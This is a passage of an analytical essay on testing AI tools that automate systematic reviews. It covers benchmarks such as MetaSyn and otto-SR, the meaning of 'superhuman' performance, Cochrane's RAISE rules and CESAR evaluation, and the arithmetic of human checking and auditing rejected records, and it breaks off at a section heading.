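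Xie and colleagues tested several language models and methods and concluded that all were "far from perfect". Systems that found more of the relevant articles at the start did not necessarily select better ones afterwards. The eligibility criteria in the systems' reports could also differ considerably from the human reviewers' criteria.

The answer key makes it hard to know how bad this is. It contains only the articles that the team could match to PubMed, on average 67.7% of the studies listed in each test review. Every other article in the collection counts as ineligible, even if it reports a trial that the original reviewers overlooked or is an unlisted second paper from a trial they included.

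MetaSyn also lacks a human comparison. Measured against the Cochrane lists, the non-Cochrane reviews in the study by Useem and colleagues would have had a sensitivity of only 54%. A human team given MetaSyn's fixed collection of articles would presumably do better, but nobody knows how much better, so we can't tell from a system's score whether it falls short of a competent team. The benchmark is more useful for finding where a system loses studies, because it scores the search and the later selection separately.

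Comparisons between systems have a similar limitation. *ReviewPilot* (2026) reports better screening and extraction scores than AgentSLR, the system in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), on the same epidemiological reviews. This shows that ReviewPilot agreed more closely with the original reviewers, which could be because it made fewer mistakes or because it repeated more of theirs.

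*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (McGuire, November 2026) is one of the most recent tests. It compared six AI tools, including the agents Codex and Claude Code, against a published review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. In the first searches, five tools together found 57 of the articles, and the best single tool found 42. With access to a university library, Codex went from 42 to 82 and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Much of the initial failure was therefore due to limited access to the articles rather than poor understanding of them.

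McGuire then gave three tools all 102 articles and asked which ones discussed the Spanish plume substantially. All three identified the 18 that did, but they also included between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing. Even on the most selective tool's list, about two-thirds of the articles were wrongly included. Some of these cases are probably matters of judgement, because "substantially" is vague, but it is hard to explain an error rate of 79% that way.

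Two experts also read the tools' written summaries without knowing which tool had produced them. They found the summaries largely accurate but not very insightful, with some unsupported claims, misquotations and exaggerated statements of consensus. A test that compared only lists of studies would miss these faults.

There is even less evidence on systems that produce a complete manuscript. Cruz and colleagues report that the developers of LUMEN, a team of 11 AI agents, compared its results with published meta-analyses on 13 outcomes and found that they agreed in direction. The reported median cost was $22.65 per review. Agreement in direction is a weak test, because if most published meta-analyses favour the treatment, a program that always reported a benefit would usually agree with them too.

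Meta-pipe's developers have published no validation data, and they acknowledge that otto-SR has shown its pipeline works, while they have only described one that could. Cruz and colleagues built PARIS, and so far only one of its own agents has evaluated its output. When they audited two of its runs, they found incomplete searches and study counts that changed as one agent handed over to the next.

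### Older models and missing evaluations

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced:

| Test | Models | Human comparison | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR, screening and extraction | GPT-4.1, o3-mini | Graduate-level researchers | Original decisions for screening, adjudicated answers for extraction |
| Study selection in five projects | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 | None | Human reviewers' decisions |
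| Screening in software engineering | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | Consensus, or one researcher |
| Extraction from insomnia trials | GPT-4o, o3 | None | Two reviewers' consensus |
| Extraction from six meta-analyses | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3, GPT-4o-mini | None | Fresh extraction checked by two people |
| Extraction from COVID-19 modelling papers | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 | Agreement within pairs of reviewers | Two reviewers, with a third settling disagreements |

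All the models in this table date from 2024 or 2025, and several were the cheaper versions available at the time, so their failures are poor evidence of what models released in 2026 can do. Newer models probably omit fewer results and draw fewer wrong inferences from abstracts, and rerunning the same tests would be a cheap way to check. But a better model would not agree much more often with a reviewer about whether Volvo Trucks is part of the software industry, unless the reviewer wrote down a definition.

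Tests of the latest tools are scarcer, and McGuire's covers only one review. Tests also take time to publish, so review teams will usually be using newer models than those in the published evidence. A more basic problem is that, of the tests in the table, only otto-SR's had separate people do the same task as the tool and scored both against the same answer key.

Many papers contain no evaluation. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) analysed 888 papers on automating systematic reviews. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of the papers about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9.3% of the papers about language models. Papers that described more elaborate systems tended to report more evaluation. Of the papers that simply prompted a language model, 13.4% had no evaluation, but all of those whose models retrieved documents, had been specially adapted or worked as agents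 had one.

Some of the papers behind the figure for software products probably report reviews done with a product rather than tests of it, so the figure is less damning than it looks. It still matters to anyone choosing a product, because a report of successful use provides no error rate.

Zabaleta and Lin also compared the overall verdict of each language-model paper with the limitations it reported:

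| Overall verdict | Papers | Reported that the system fell short of what its intended use required |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | 118 | 52% |
| Positive with caveats | 57 | 67% |
| Mixed or negative | 38 | 79% |

About half of the papers with an entirely positive verdict also reported that the system was not yet reliable or accurate enough for the job. The researchers were judging their own systems and may have had different standards in mind. Still, a reader who relies on the overall verdict will probably often get too favourable an impression.

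To make such evaluations easier to check, Zabaleta and Lin propose a reporting checklist to supplement PRISMA, the standard guideline for reporting systematic reviews. Every team would report which system it used, what the system was used for, what people checked, and how the system had failed. Teams with more complex systems would disclose more technical detail, such as the full prompts or how several agents resolved conflicts. The amount of testing expected would depend on the consequences of an error, so a simple prompt used to exclude studies, with no human review of its decisions, would need stronger evidence than an elaborate system that only helps with the wording.

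## What "superhuman" could mean for a systematic review

In the first abstract on otto-SR, which Price reposted in June 2025, Christian Cao's team concluded that language models can conduct and update systematic reviews "autonomously" and "with superhuman performance". In the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, the team writes of "high performance" instead and drops the claim about doing 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. The team also states there that two people reviewed all discrepancies and verified the screening and extraction behind the new meta-analyses.

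The team described its screening and extraction results differently in the two versions, but the scores are the same. The human checks may have taken place all along, but the first abstract didn't mention them. The team has not clearly given up the stronger claim. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026, also called *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, still uses the phrase "superhuman performance", though without "autonomously".

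"Superhuman" means little until someone specifies the task, the people used for comparison, the reference standard and how serious each kind of error is. otto-SR outscored people at screening and extraction, but nobody compared it with people at rating risk of bias, so its results can't support a claim about whole reviews. The label also depends on which people the system is compared with. If one reviewer gets 100 of 1,000 numbers wrong, a pair gets 60 wrong and the best team in the field gets 20 wrong, then a system that gets 40 wrong is superhuman compared with the pair but not with the best team.

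Researchers who test language software ran into this problem earlier. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them. Declerck and colleagues point out that the chess computer Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov, whereas language researchers often estimated human performance only vaguely. On one SuperGLUE task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the number the systems answered. On another, the workers who set the human score earned $3.60 an hour.

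Some of the official answers were also wrong. For a question about what changes an object's motion, the answer key listed "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Anyone who understood the question would lose a point, while a program that had learned quirks of the dataset might not. The language models in that study are long out of date, but using a better model would not fix the flaws in the test.

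Weighting errors by their importance can reverse a ranking of screeners. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are eligible. A human team misses two of them and keeps 20 ineligible records, for a total of 22 errors. A system misses one and keeps 80 ineligible records, for a total of 81. The system is still the better screener if finding one more eligible study is worth reading 60 more ineligible papers.

A specific version of the "superhuman" claim would be that otto-SR extracted fewer wrong values than pairs of graduate-level researchers did in seven reviews, judged against adjudicated answers, with every data point counting equally. This is more modest than "superhuman", but someone could check it. Other specific claims fall into five groups that need quite different evidence.

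### Fewer factual errors

The simplest meaning is that a system makes fewer factual errors than a human workflow. An evaluator could establish this by judging answers from both without knowing which produced them, including a sample of the answers on which they agree. The otto-SR extraction test comes fairly close to this design.

Even so, a system that makes fewer errors can produce a worse review. Suppose a meta-analysis pools 25 equally weighted trials, and each mistake changes one trial's effect by 2 minutes. The human extractors get ten trials wrong, six in the treatment's favour and four against it. Most of these errors cancel out, and the pooled estimate moves by (12 − 8) ÷ 25, or 0.16 minutes. The system gets only five trials wrong, but always in the treatment's favour, so the estimate moves by 10 ÷ 25, or 0.4 minutes, which is two and a half times as far.

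An evaluator should therefore also rerun each meta-analysis with the corrected data and report how far the system's errors and the human errors moved the result.

### Less variation between runs than between teams

A second possible claim is that a system is superhuman in reliability. Human teams that review the same question often get different answers, and a system's repeated runs might differ less. To test this, several teams and several runs would start from the same question in ordinary words, and the spread of pooled estimates within each group would then be compared. Comparing only statistical significance would be too crude, because Useem and colleagues found that similar effects often differed in significance.

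The human half of this test hardly exists, because it would require many teams to do the same review from scratch. The machine half is cheap, and a system can pass it while being badly wrong. Suppose the true effect is 5 minutes and five human teams report 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A system that always picks the time point most favourable to the treatment reports 9 minutes on every run. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error as follows:

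average squared error = bias² + variance

The teams have no bias and a variance of 2, so their average squared error is 2. The system has no variance but a bias of 4, so its average squared error is 16, and every run is further from the truth than the worst human team.

Five runs of one system are also a poor match for five teams, because they are more like one reviewer doing the same job five times. It is fairer to compare the teams with five systems developed separately using different models. An evaluator could also reword the question or shuffle the order of the papers, since a system that is consistent only when nothing changes isn't very reliable.

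Consistency is still useful, because two guideline panels that used the same system would at least start from the same numbers. But when the protocol leaves a real choice open, disagreement between human teams lets readers see that the answer depends on that choice. Readers can't see this if the system makes the same choice in every run.

### Agreement with experts

Some evaluators ask whether a system agrees with experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another, as in the alternative annotator test. A good result suggests that the system could replace one of the experts. It doesn't show that the system is better than they are, even if it agrees with them more than they agree with one another.

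Suppose three experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 70. On the other 30, one expert disagrees with the other two, and each expert is in the minority ten times. Any two experts then agree on 80 questions, while a system that always gives the majority answer agrees with each expert on 90.

| | Agreement with an expert | Correct if the majority is always right | Correct if the minority is right on all 30 |
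|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| System that gives the majority answer | 90% | 100% | 70% |

The last two columns assume that the experts are right whenever all three agree. The system's agreement with the experts is the same whether it is more accurate than all of them or less accurate than all of them. Xu, Walder and Xu's method can sometimes use agreement to show superiority on factual questions, but only on the assumption that the system doesn't share too many of the majority's mistakes. Matters of judgement have no accuracy to infer, so this test can show parity at most.

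### Closer estimates of what large trials find

A more ambitious test would compare reviews with later trial results instead of with reviewers' opinions. A meta-analysis of small trials is partly a forecast of what a large trial would find. Before a large trial's results came out, an evaluator could have a system and several human teams review the same evidence, then see whose estimate was closest to the result.

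Human reviewers have a mixed record on this test. *Discrepancies Between Meta-Analyses and Subsequent Large Randomized, Controlled Trials* (LeLorier, Grégoire and colleagues, 1997) compared 12 trials of at least 1,000 patients each with 19 earlier meta-analyses on the same topics. Across 40 outcomes, the kappa for agreement was only in the range statisticians call "fair". Whenever a trial and a meta-analysis disagreed, only one of them had found a statistically significant effect, so they never found significant effects in opposite directions.

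The year before, *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials* (1996) had reported more favourable results. In 79 meta-analyses with at least one trial of 1,000 or more patients, the large and smaller trials agreed 90% of the time. When the researchers defined "large" by statistical power instead, the figure was 82%. They found plausible explanations for ten of the 15 disagreements, most often that the control groups had different rates of the outcome.

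The two studies probably differ partly because they measured agreement differently. Suppose a meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.98) and the later trial gives 0.85 (0.71 to 1.02). The estimates are compatible, but only the first is statistically significant, so they count as a disagreement if agreement is judged by significance.

Sivakumar and Peyton (2016), in *Poor agreement in significant findings between meta-analyses and subsequent large randomized trials*, found that earlier meta-analyses correctly predicted the statistical significance of 35 of 57 outcomes (61%) in anaesthesia and the care of surgical patients, with a kappa of 0.09. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

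| | Large trial significant | Large trial not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis significant | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Meta-analysis not significant | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Total | 10 | 47 | 57 |

The large trials confirmed only five of the 22 significant findings. Someone who never read a paper and always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right 47 times out of 57 (82%). A system could therefore beat the human record here just by tending to predict no significant effect.

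The most recent evidence comes from *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues, 2024), which compared trials of more than 10,000 people with pooled smaller trials of the same treatments. For the main outcomes, the two sets of odds ratios were the same on average, and only two of 35 comparisons differed by more than chance would explain. But some of the smaller trials came out after the mega-trial, so a forecaster could not have used them. Smaller trials from before the first mega-trial gave results about 5% more favourable to the treatment than the mega-trials did. If they gave an odds ratio of 0.80, the mega-trial would on average give about 0.84.

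Large trials also disagree with one another. In *Discrepancies among megatrials*, Furukawa, Streiner and Hori (2000) found 289 pairs of trials that had tested the same treatment in the same kind of patient for the same outcome. Each trial had more than 1,000 people. The results differed significantly in 27% of the pairs. Kappa for their statistical conclusions was 0.40, compared with 0.33 among the trials in the paper by LeLorier and colleagues. Furukawa and colleagues conclude that a meta-analysis agrees with a large trial about as well as another large trial does. A system therefore has little room to improve on people when the answer key is a single trial. Pooling several large trials would make a better key, but few questions have been studied in that many large trials.

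The test would also need many outcomes. If human reviews correctly predict 61% of outcomes and a system predicts 71%, an evaluator would need about 350 outcomes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Scoring people and the system on the same outcomes would probably reduce that number, but Sivakumar and Peyton found only 57 outcomes in the literature since 2000.

Data on individual patients are a more precise standard. *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis* (Tierney, Fisher and colleagues, 2020) used 18 cancer reviews whose teams had collected the original patient records, and compared the survival results from those records with results pooled from published reports. On average, the published data made treatments look about 3% better, measured by the hazard ratio, but in a single review they could be off by about 15%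 in the new treatment's favour or 10% against it.

Nobody could close much of that gap using only the reports. Tierney and colleagues could get a usable survival result from publications for just 127 of the 238 trials, and 33 trials had never been published. There is also little sign that reading the published results more precisely would help, since estimates derived from survival curves were not clearly less accurate than those taken from reported hazard ratios. So a system would have to obtain more data, perhaps by writing to investigators, which most tests of automated reviews don't measure.

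A system can also score well on forecasting without reviewing well. It could move every early estimate 5% towards no effect, based on the finding by Kastrati and colleagues. Its forecasts would probably improve, and readers might well want the correction, but a statistician could apply the same correction to a human review in a minute. A language model may also have seen the large trial's results in its training data. Only testing on trials that report after the training data end can rule this out.

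Reviewers can also do everything right and still get the forecast wrong. *Small studies may overestimate the effect sizes in critical care meta-analyses* mentions a meta-analysis that included seven trials by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, all since retracted. An extractor could copy every number from those trials perfectly and still mislead doctors. In psychology, Kvarven, in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found that the effect sizes in 15 meta-analyses differed significantly from those in replications by several laboratories. The replications were registered in advance, which rules out selective publication. A system that could identify beforehand which published results were untrustworthy would have a real advantage over most reviewers, but an extraction test would never detect it.

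### Equal quality for less time or money

Most buyers would be satisfied with a system as good as people and much cheaper. Human reviews take a lot of work. *Can we rely on the best trial?* (Glasziou, Shepperd and Brassey, 2010) cites an analysis of 37 meta-analyses that took an average of 1,139 hours each, or about 30 weeks of full-time work; the range was 216 to 2,518 hours. At that rate, 12 reviews would take seven or eight work-years, somewhat less than the 12 work-years that Cao's team estimated for otto-SR's Cochrane reviews.

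"Equal quality" is the difficult part to prove. A small test that finds no significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because it might have missed a large difference. The evaluator has to decide in advance how much worse a system could be and still count as equal, then test it on enough reviews to rule out a larger gap. The cost should include every hour people spend writing the protocol, checking the output and correcting it. None of the otto-SR abstracts reports how long the two human checkers took.

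Glasziou and colleagues also tested a shortcut that shows why saving a lot of work isn't enough. Using a random sample of 200 Cochrane reviews, they examined what would happen if a doctor relied only on the trial with the most weight in the meta-analysis. This takes a few hours at most, less than a hundredth of the work of a full review. The trial and meta-analysis effects correlated closely (0.90), and the reported agreement on statistical significance was 81%. However, that figure includes reviews with only one trial, where agreement was guaranteed. Without them, the two agreed in 96 of 132 reviews, or 73%, according to the paper's table.

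The shortcut also missed 31 of the 72 significant effects that the full meta-analyses found. It can be a sensible choice for a doctor with no review to consult, but it isn't superhuman reviewing. A system that is fast and agrees with published reviews most of the time could also miss many significant effects.

Even a system that matched people at a fraction of the cost would be better described in those words than as "superhuman". Declerck and colleagues note that machines easily outperform people at arithmetic and at tasks that need a huge memory. Software has searched databases faster than people for decades, and nobody thinks it has better judgement for that reason.

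### Can a system be better than the people who define the right answer?

There is an argument that no test could ever show a system to be superhuman at reviewing:

1. To be superhuman at a task, a system must be right more often than people are.
2. In a systematic review, competent human reviewers decide what is right.
3. A system that departs from their decision is therefore wrong, and a system that follows it can only equal them.
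4. So no system can be superhuman at systematic reviews.

The second premise is false for factual questions. If the Lima paper reports 30 extra minutes of sleep, −30 is wrong even if every reviewer enters it, because the number in the paper is the standard. Without that standard, the studies of extraction errors could not have found mistakes that whole teams had made and accepted.

People can make the rules of a task without being the best at following them. Computers beat people at chess, even though people invented the game and decide what counts as checkmate. The fact that people wrote the paper, the protocol and the definition of a standard deviation therefore doesn't support the argument.

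Even if a person has to confirm a system's answer, people can verify that the system did better than they did, provided the question has an answer they can check. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, a reviewer who overlooked a trial among 10,000 records can recognise within minutes that it is eligible once someone points it out.

The second premise is also vague about who sets the standard. If a panel of experts sets it after spending a week on each trial, a system could match the panel more often than an ordinary pair of reviewers does. It would be coherent to claim that the system predicts this panel better than the pair does, but another panel might have set a different standard.

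For open judgements, the argument is mostly right. No document settles whether the people in the Lima trial had chronic insomnia, or whether the rhBMP-2 teams should have pooled all types of surgery. A system that takes one side can't be more correct than the people who take the other.

But the same reasoning also rules out the claim that people are better at these decisions, because if there is no right answer, an experienced reviewer can't find it any more than the system can. Declerck and colleagues conclude something similar about language tests, where they see no good evidence that models were superhuman or that people were still ahead.

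They also object to the assumption that every question has a single true answer, and describe two ways of collecting human answers. Under a prescriptive approach, everyone has to apply one written interpretation, so a departure from it is an error. Under a descriptive approach, the researchers want to record how people differ. Review teams could use the prescriptive approach for anything their protocol settles and the descriptive approach for the rest. In much current testing, evaluators make the mistake of collecting descriptive answers and scoring them as if they were prescriptive.

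Some judgements fall between the two because they concern facts that the trial report doesn't reveal. Reviewers of the blanket trials can't tell from the papers whether participants' knowledge of their treatment influenced their sleep diaries, but they can guess more or less accurately. An evaluator could collect many small trials that a system and human reviewers had rated for risk of bias, wait for large trials of the same treatments, and see whose "high risk" trials differed more from the later results. This wouldn't show who was right about a particular trial, but it could show whose ratings were more informative overall, and a system could in principle outperform the human reviewers.

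### Better judgement without a right answer

When two defensible answers remain, one way a reviewer or a system can handle the choice well is to give reasons that a reader can check. "High risk because 30% of the treated group dropped out" is more useful than "high risk", since a reader can look up the dropout rate and decide whether it matters. An evaluator could sample reasons from both people and the system, hide who wrote them, and count how many rest on a false statement about the trial or fail to support the rating.

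Declerck and colleagues want systems to explain their answers before anyone calls them superhuman, but they warn that a system may give the right answer with the wrong explanation, and that its explanation often doesn't reflect how it reached the answer. A reader of a review can still accept a rating if the stated reason is true and justifies it, even if the system didn't use that reason. The mismatch matters more for the next trial, because a system that rated the first one for some other reason may not apply the stated reason again.

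Consistency across trials needs its own test. A reviewer who rates one trial at high risk of bias because 30% of participants dropped out should rate a similar trial the same way, unless they can name a relevant difference. An evaluator could take a real trial report, change something that should be irrelevant, such as the journal, the investigators' country or which treatment came out ahead, and see whether the rating changes when the methods stay the same. Reviewers who rate the trial more harshly when they dislike its result are being inconsistent. A system might do this less than people do, and the evaluator could establish that without deciding which rating was correct. But a system that gave every trial the same rating would also pass, so the evaluator must also check that its ratings respond to changes in the methods.

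The best judgement may sometimes be to report a range of results instead of a single answer. For the blanket review, a system that reported every defensible result would have given readers more information than a team that published only 9.0 minutes. An evaluator could measure this by asking ten independent teams to do the review, and having the system and each team state the range of results they consider defensible. The evaluator would then count how many of the other teams' estimates fell inside each range.

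A range from −60 to 60 minutes would contain all ten teams' estimates but be useless, so the width has to count as well. If the system's range contained nine of the ten estimates, and the teams' own ranges were just as wide but typically contained only six of the other nine, the system would predict where competent reviewers differ better than the reviewers themselves. This test would not detect whether the system had missed a defensible choice that none of the ten teams had thought of.

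## What oversight automated reviews need

A system that made fewer mistakes than any human team would still make some, and the people who publish its reviews would have to answer for them. In November 2025, four organisations that set standards for reviews published joint rules on using AI: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (a health evidence organisation at the University of Adelaide) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence.

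### What the current rules require

In *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) hold authors responsible for everything in their review, including the decision to use AI. Authors may use it if they can show that it won't undermine the review's rigour. They must report any use in which AI makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, which number to extract or how certain the evidence is. They should name the tool, its version and the date, explain how they checked its output, and declare any interest they have in it. They generally don't need to report using AI to help with spelling or grammar.

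Flemyng and colleagues also call on developers to publish how their tools work, what data they tested them on and where the tools perform badly. The four organisations can't force developers to do this, but review authors who lack the information will struggle to justify using the tool.

The statement supports a set of guidance papers called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas and Hair report in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)* that the first version appeared in September 2024 and grew to three papers in summer 2025, which the team has updated twice since. One paper lists the duties of each group, another covers building and testing tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. Developers should publish unfavourable test results as well as good ones, and should not market a tool for reviews without robust evaluations.

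Authors choosing a tool ask about its purpose, training and test data, validation, ease of use, licence and documentation. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain why test data must be separate from training data by comparing two medical students, one who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper and one who scored 68% without cheating.

The March 2026 revision, which Cochrane reproduces in part, sorts uses of AI into five levels:

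| Level | What the review team must do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Acknowledge and allow for any limitations |
| Human verification required | Check the output, typically by reading all of it |
| Requires validation within the review | Test the tool in this review and find its performance adequate, for example comparable to people's |
| Exploratory and supplementary use | Treat the output as a starting point or an extra |
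| Not acceptable for use | Not rely on it |

Ella Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy and research integrity, explained how this applies to language models in *Right tool, right job* in June 2026. Flemyng writes that authors must generally either verify the tool's output or validate the tool within their review. Thomas and Hair list drafting text as needing verification, and screening, data extraction and quality assessment as needing validation. A person therefore has to read every sentence the AI drafts, but not necessarily check every number it extracts. Validation estimates how often a tool is wrong without correcting its individual mistakes. If a team validates a tool at 95% accuracy and then lets it extract 1,000 numbers unchecked, about 50 will be wrong.

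The requirement for "human oversight" is also weaker than it sounds. According to Flemyng, review authors meet it if they assess the tool, show that it won't compromise the review, and report how they used it. In an example by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, a tool that performs well enough can make the abstract screening decisions itself, as long as it flags disagreements and people can audit every decision. A review could follow these rules even if nobody checked most of the decisions.

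Cochrane acknowledged in 2025 that there was no consensus on how accurate AI must be, and that people tend to assume human reviewers are 100% accurate, which is rarely true. Cochrane (2026) reported in September that work was under way to add guidance on AI to the PRISMA reporting guideline.

Early evidence on disclosure is discouraging. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* (Bastounis, Lagojda and Sheppard, 2026) examined 188 reviews with a dedicated statement about AI use. In 92% of them, the authors had used AI or other automation to help write the manuscript. Only 42% referred to a preregistered protocol, and too few shared their prompts or explained how people had validated the output. The sample excludes reviews whose authors used AI without a statement, which may be worse. Many of the reviews were also probably written before the joint rules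 came out, so it is too early to treat the study as a test of those rules.

### How Cochrane is testing tools

Reviewers have used automation for years without knowing how well it works. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, assess health technologies or write guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but respondents often stopped using tools, mainly because they knew too little about how well the tools performed.

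Cochrane invited developers to submit tools for a study called CESAR and received 48 submissions. Staff first removed tools that were unaffordable, not yet available or untested, which left 18. They scored these on four criteria, giving double weight to how well the tool followed RAISE and how well its developers had evaluated it. Nine went forward, but two of those dropped out because they had no public evaluation studies. Seven volunteer advisers then ranked the rest and chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Cochrane excluded any tool whose agents carried out several tasks with no human oversight.

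Cochrane chose these tools without trying them, based on what their developers had submitted, and says that selection is not an endorsement. Gartlehner's slides in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* give otto-SR 7 out of 10 for following RAISE, Nested Knowledge 8 and Laser AI 6. These scores don't show which tool makes the fewest mistakes.

CESAR will use 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, with tools assigned at random. The team will compare screening and data extraction done by people alone, by people with AI, and by AI alone. The difference between the last two should show directly how much human checking adds. The team will also repeat the fully automated tasks ten times in a day to see whether the results change, and trace how errors affect the meta-analyses. In March 2026, Cochrane expected results late that year. The analysis will be exploratory, and 10 to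 15 reviews are too few to give precise answers for every kind of topic.

Cochrane stops testing a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that kept 17 of 20 eligible studies would remain in testing, because its sensitivity would be 85% with an interval from 62% to 97%. The rule is sensible for deciding whether a tool deserves more testing, but poor for deciding whether to rely on it. Oncoscope (2026), a company promoting its own review system, nevertheless advertises results "far exceeding CESAR study futility boundaries", which are the limits, such as 80% sensitivity, below which Cochrane stops testing.

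Rupa Sarkar, Cochrane's editor-in-chief since March 2026, is sceptical of the current tools. In Nature's *Why AI can’t be trusted to write scientific reviews*, Sarkar argues that human specialists are needed to define a good question and interpret the results. Sarkar also says experts must verify the output because models invent information. Most of the tools Cochrane found came from private companies and were closed to inspection, so according to Sarkar, nobody can check whether a tool tends to include trials that favour one drug company.

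This last point is too strong. A team can change the sponsor's name in a set of trial reports and see whether the tool's decisions change, even if it can't see how the tool works. But this test would find only the biases someone thought to look for, so Sarkar is right that independent reviewers have reason to prefer open tools.

### When developers report on their own tools

Conflict-of-interest rules have already led a journal to retract an article it had invited. In January 2025 *Cochrane Evidence Synthesis and Methods* asked staff at Nested Knowledge to write about AutoLit, the company's review software. It published their article in October and retracted it the following June because their jobs at the company broke Cochrane's policy on interests. Retraction Watch's *‘Disappointed’: Cochrane journal asked researchers to publish article, then retracted it* reports that they had disclosed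 their affiliations and equity. A Cochrane spokesperson said the journal found the problem after noticing that the article had no conflict-of-interest statement. The retraction notice cited an editorial oversight.

The company's chief executive, Kevin Kallmes, had asked for a correction instead, and asked where inventors are supposed to publish their methods. The question is fair, because the joint rules tell developers to publish their evaluations. Cochrane can still reasonably keep developers out of its own journal, since readers may take publication there as approval. Flemyng similarly advises authors that it can be a reason not to use a tool if claims about its performance are based only on its developers' own studies. Developers can publish elsewhere, but someone independent has to repeat the test.

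Independence is hard to achieve even then. Nested Knowledge also supplies one of the two tools in CESAR. Gartlehner, who presented the study, declares that RTI International, one of Gartlehner's institutions, bought equity in Nested Knowledge in 2024, but reports no personal relationship with either developer. Readers can take this interest into account, but it would be better if people with no stake in either company graded the errors without knowing which tool made them.

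### What a checker adds

Human checking can help only if the checker is right when the system is wrong. Suppose a checker works out every answer independently, and the team adopts the checker's answer whenever it differs from the system's. Every final answer then matches the checker's, so the review is exactly as accurate as the checker would have been alone.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no items, with a system that is right on 95%, a checker who is right on 90%, and independent errors:

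| System | Checker | Items | Result if the checker always prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 855 | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 45 | Corrected |
| Right | Wrong | 95 | Made wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Wrong |

The checker corrects 45 mistakes and introduces 95, so the review would have been more accurate without any checking.

A better rule lets checkers override the system only if they cite the passage in the study report that proves it wrong. This would prevent many mistaken overrides, because checkers would notice their own misreadings while looking for the passage. If the rule stopped 80 of the 95 mistaken overrides and none of the correct ones, 20 items would still be wrong, fewer than with the system or the checker alone. It would have to stop more than 50 of the 95 to improve on the unchecked system.

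Sometimes the checker has no passage to cite, as when the system enters zero severe infections for a trial whose report never mentions infections. The checker should then list the parts of the report and its supplements they searched, so that someone else can repeat the search.

Checkers usually see the system's answer first. The final error rate then depends on the system's error rate (*e*), the share of its errors that the checker catches (*c*), and the share of its correct answers that the checker wrongly changes (*s*).

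error rate after checking = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

A checker that catches 60% of a system's errors but spoils 1% of its correct answers would lower a 5% error rate to about 3%. If the system were wrong on only 1% of items, the checker would raise the error rate to about 1.4%. As systems improve, careless corrections matter more, so requiring evidence for each correction becomes more useful.

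The share of errors caught may also fall as systems improve. People tend to accept plausible suggestions from a machine, which psychologists call automation bias, and someone who has found 200 correct numbers in a row may stop checking them against the papers. People also miss errors when they check each other's work. In the randomised trial of extraction methods described earlier, 16% of items were still wrong after a second person had checked them.

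In that trial, people checked other people's work, so its figure may not apply to AI output. A model's wrong answers may be harder to spot because they are usually fluent and correctly formatted, or easier to spot if each comes with a quotation. Review teams can plant errors and measure the share their own checkers catch. They can also have a checker answer some items before seeing the system's answers, and compare the share of errors caught on those items with the share caught on the rest. A large difference would suggest that the checker trusts the system too much.

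### Auditing the studies a system rejected

A system that screens for a large review may reject 20,000 records. A common safeguard is to read a random sample of them, but this is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose someone reads 300 rejected records and finds no eligible study. The highest miss rate compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that solves:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

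The answer is about 1%. Among 20,000 rejected records, that still allows about 200 missed studies, which is far more than most reviews include.

In a more realistic case, 30 studies are eligible and the system has rejected ten of them. A random sample of 300 records has an 86% chance of containing none of the ten, so the audit would probably miss the loss of a third of the eligible studies. The team would have to read about 5,200 records to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

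Auditors should therefore look where mistakes are most likely. They can start with records that a second model would have kept, abstracts that lack the information needed to apply a criterion, and papers that earlier reviews included. Suppose a second model would have kept 600 of the 20,000 rejected records, and eight of the ten missed studies are among them. An auditor who read those 600 would find all eight, whereas a random sample of 600 would contain 0.3 missed studies on average. A small random sample of the other records is still worthwhile because it might reveal a common kind of mistake that both models make.

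For data extraction, it makes more sense to choose which items to check by how much they matter. Suppose a form has 48 items for each of 20 trials, or 960 in total. If the main meta-analysis needs a mean, a standard deviation and a number of patients for each of two groups per trial, a person can check all 120 of those numbers, and the team can sample the other 840 items. The team should also look for eligible results that the system left out, since omissions were a major weakness in the extraction tests.

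### Third reviewers, paired models and source links

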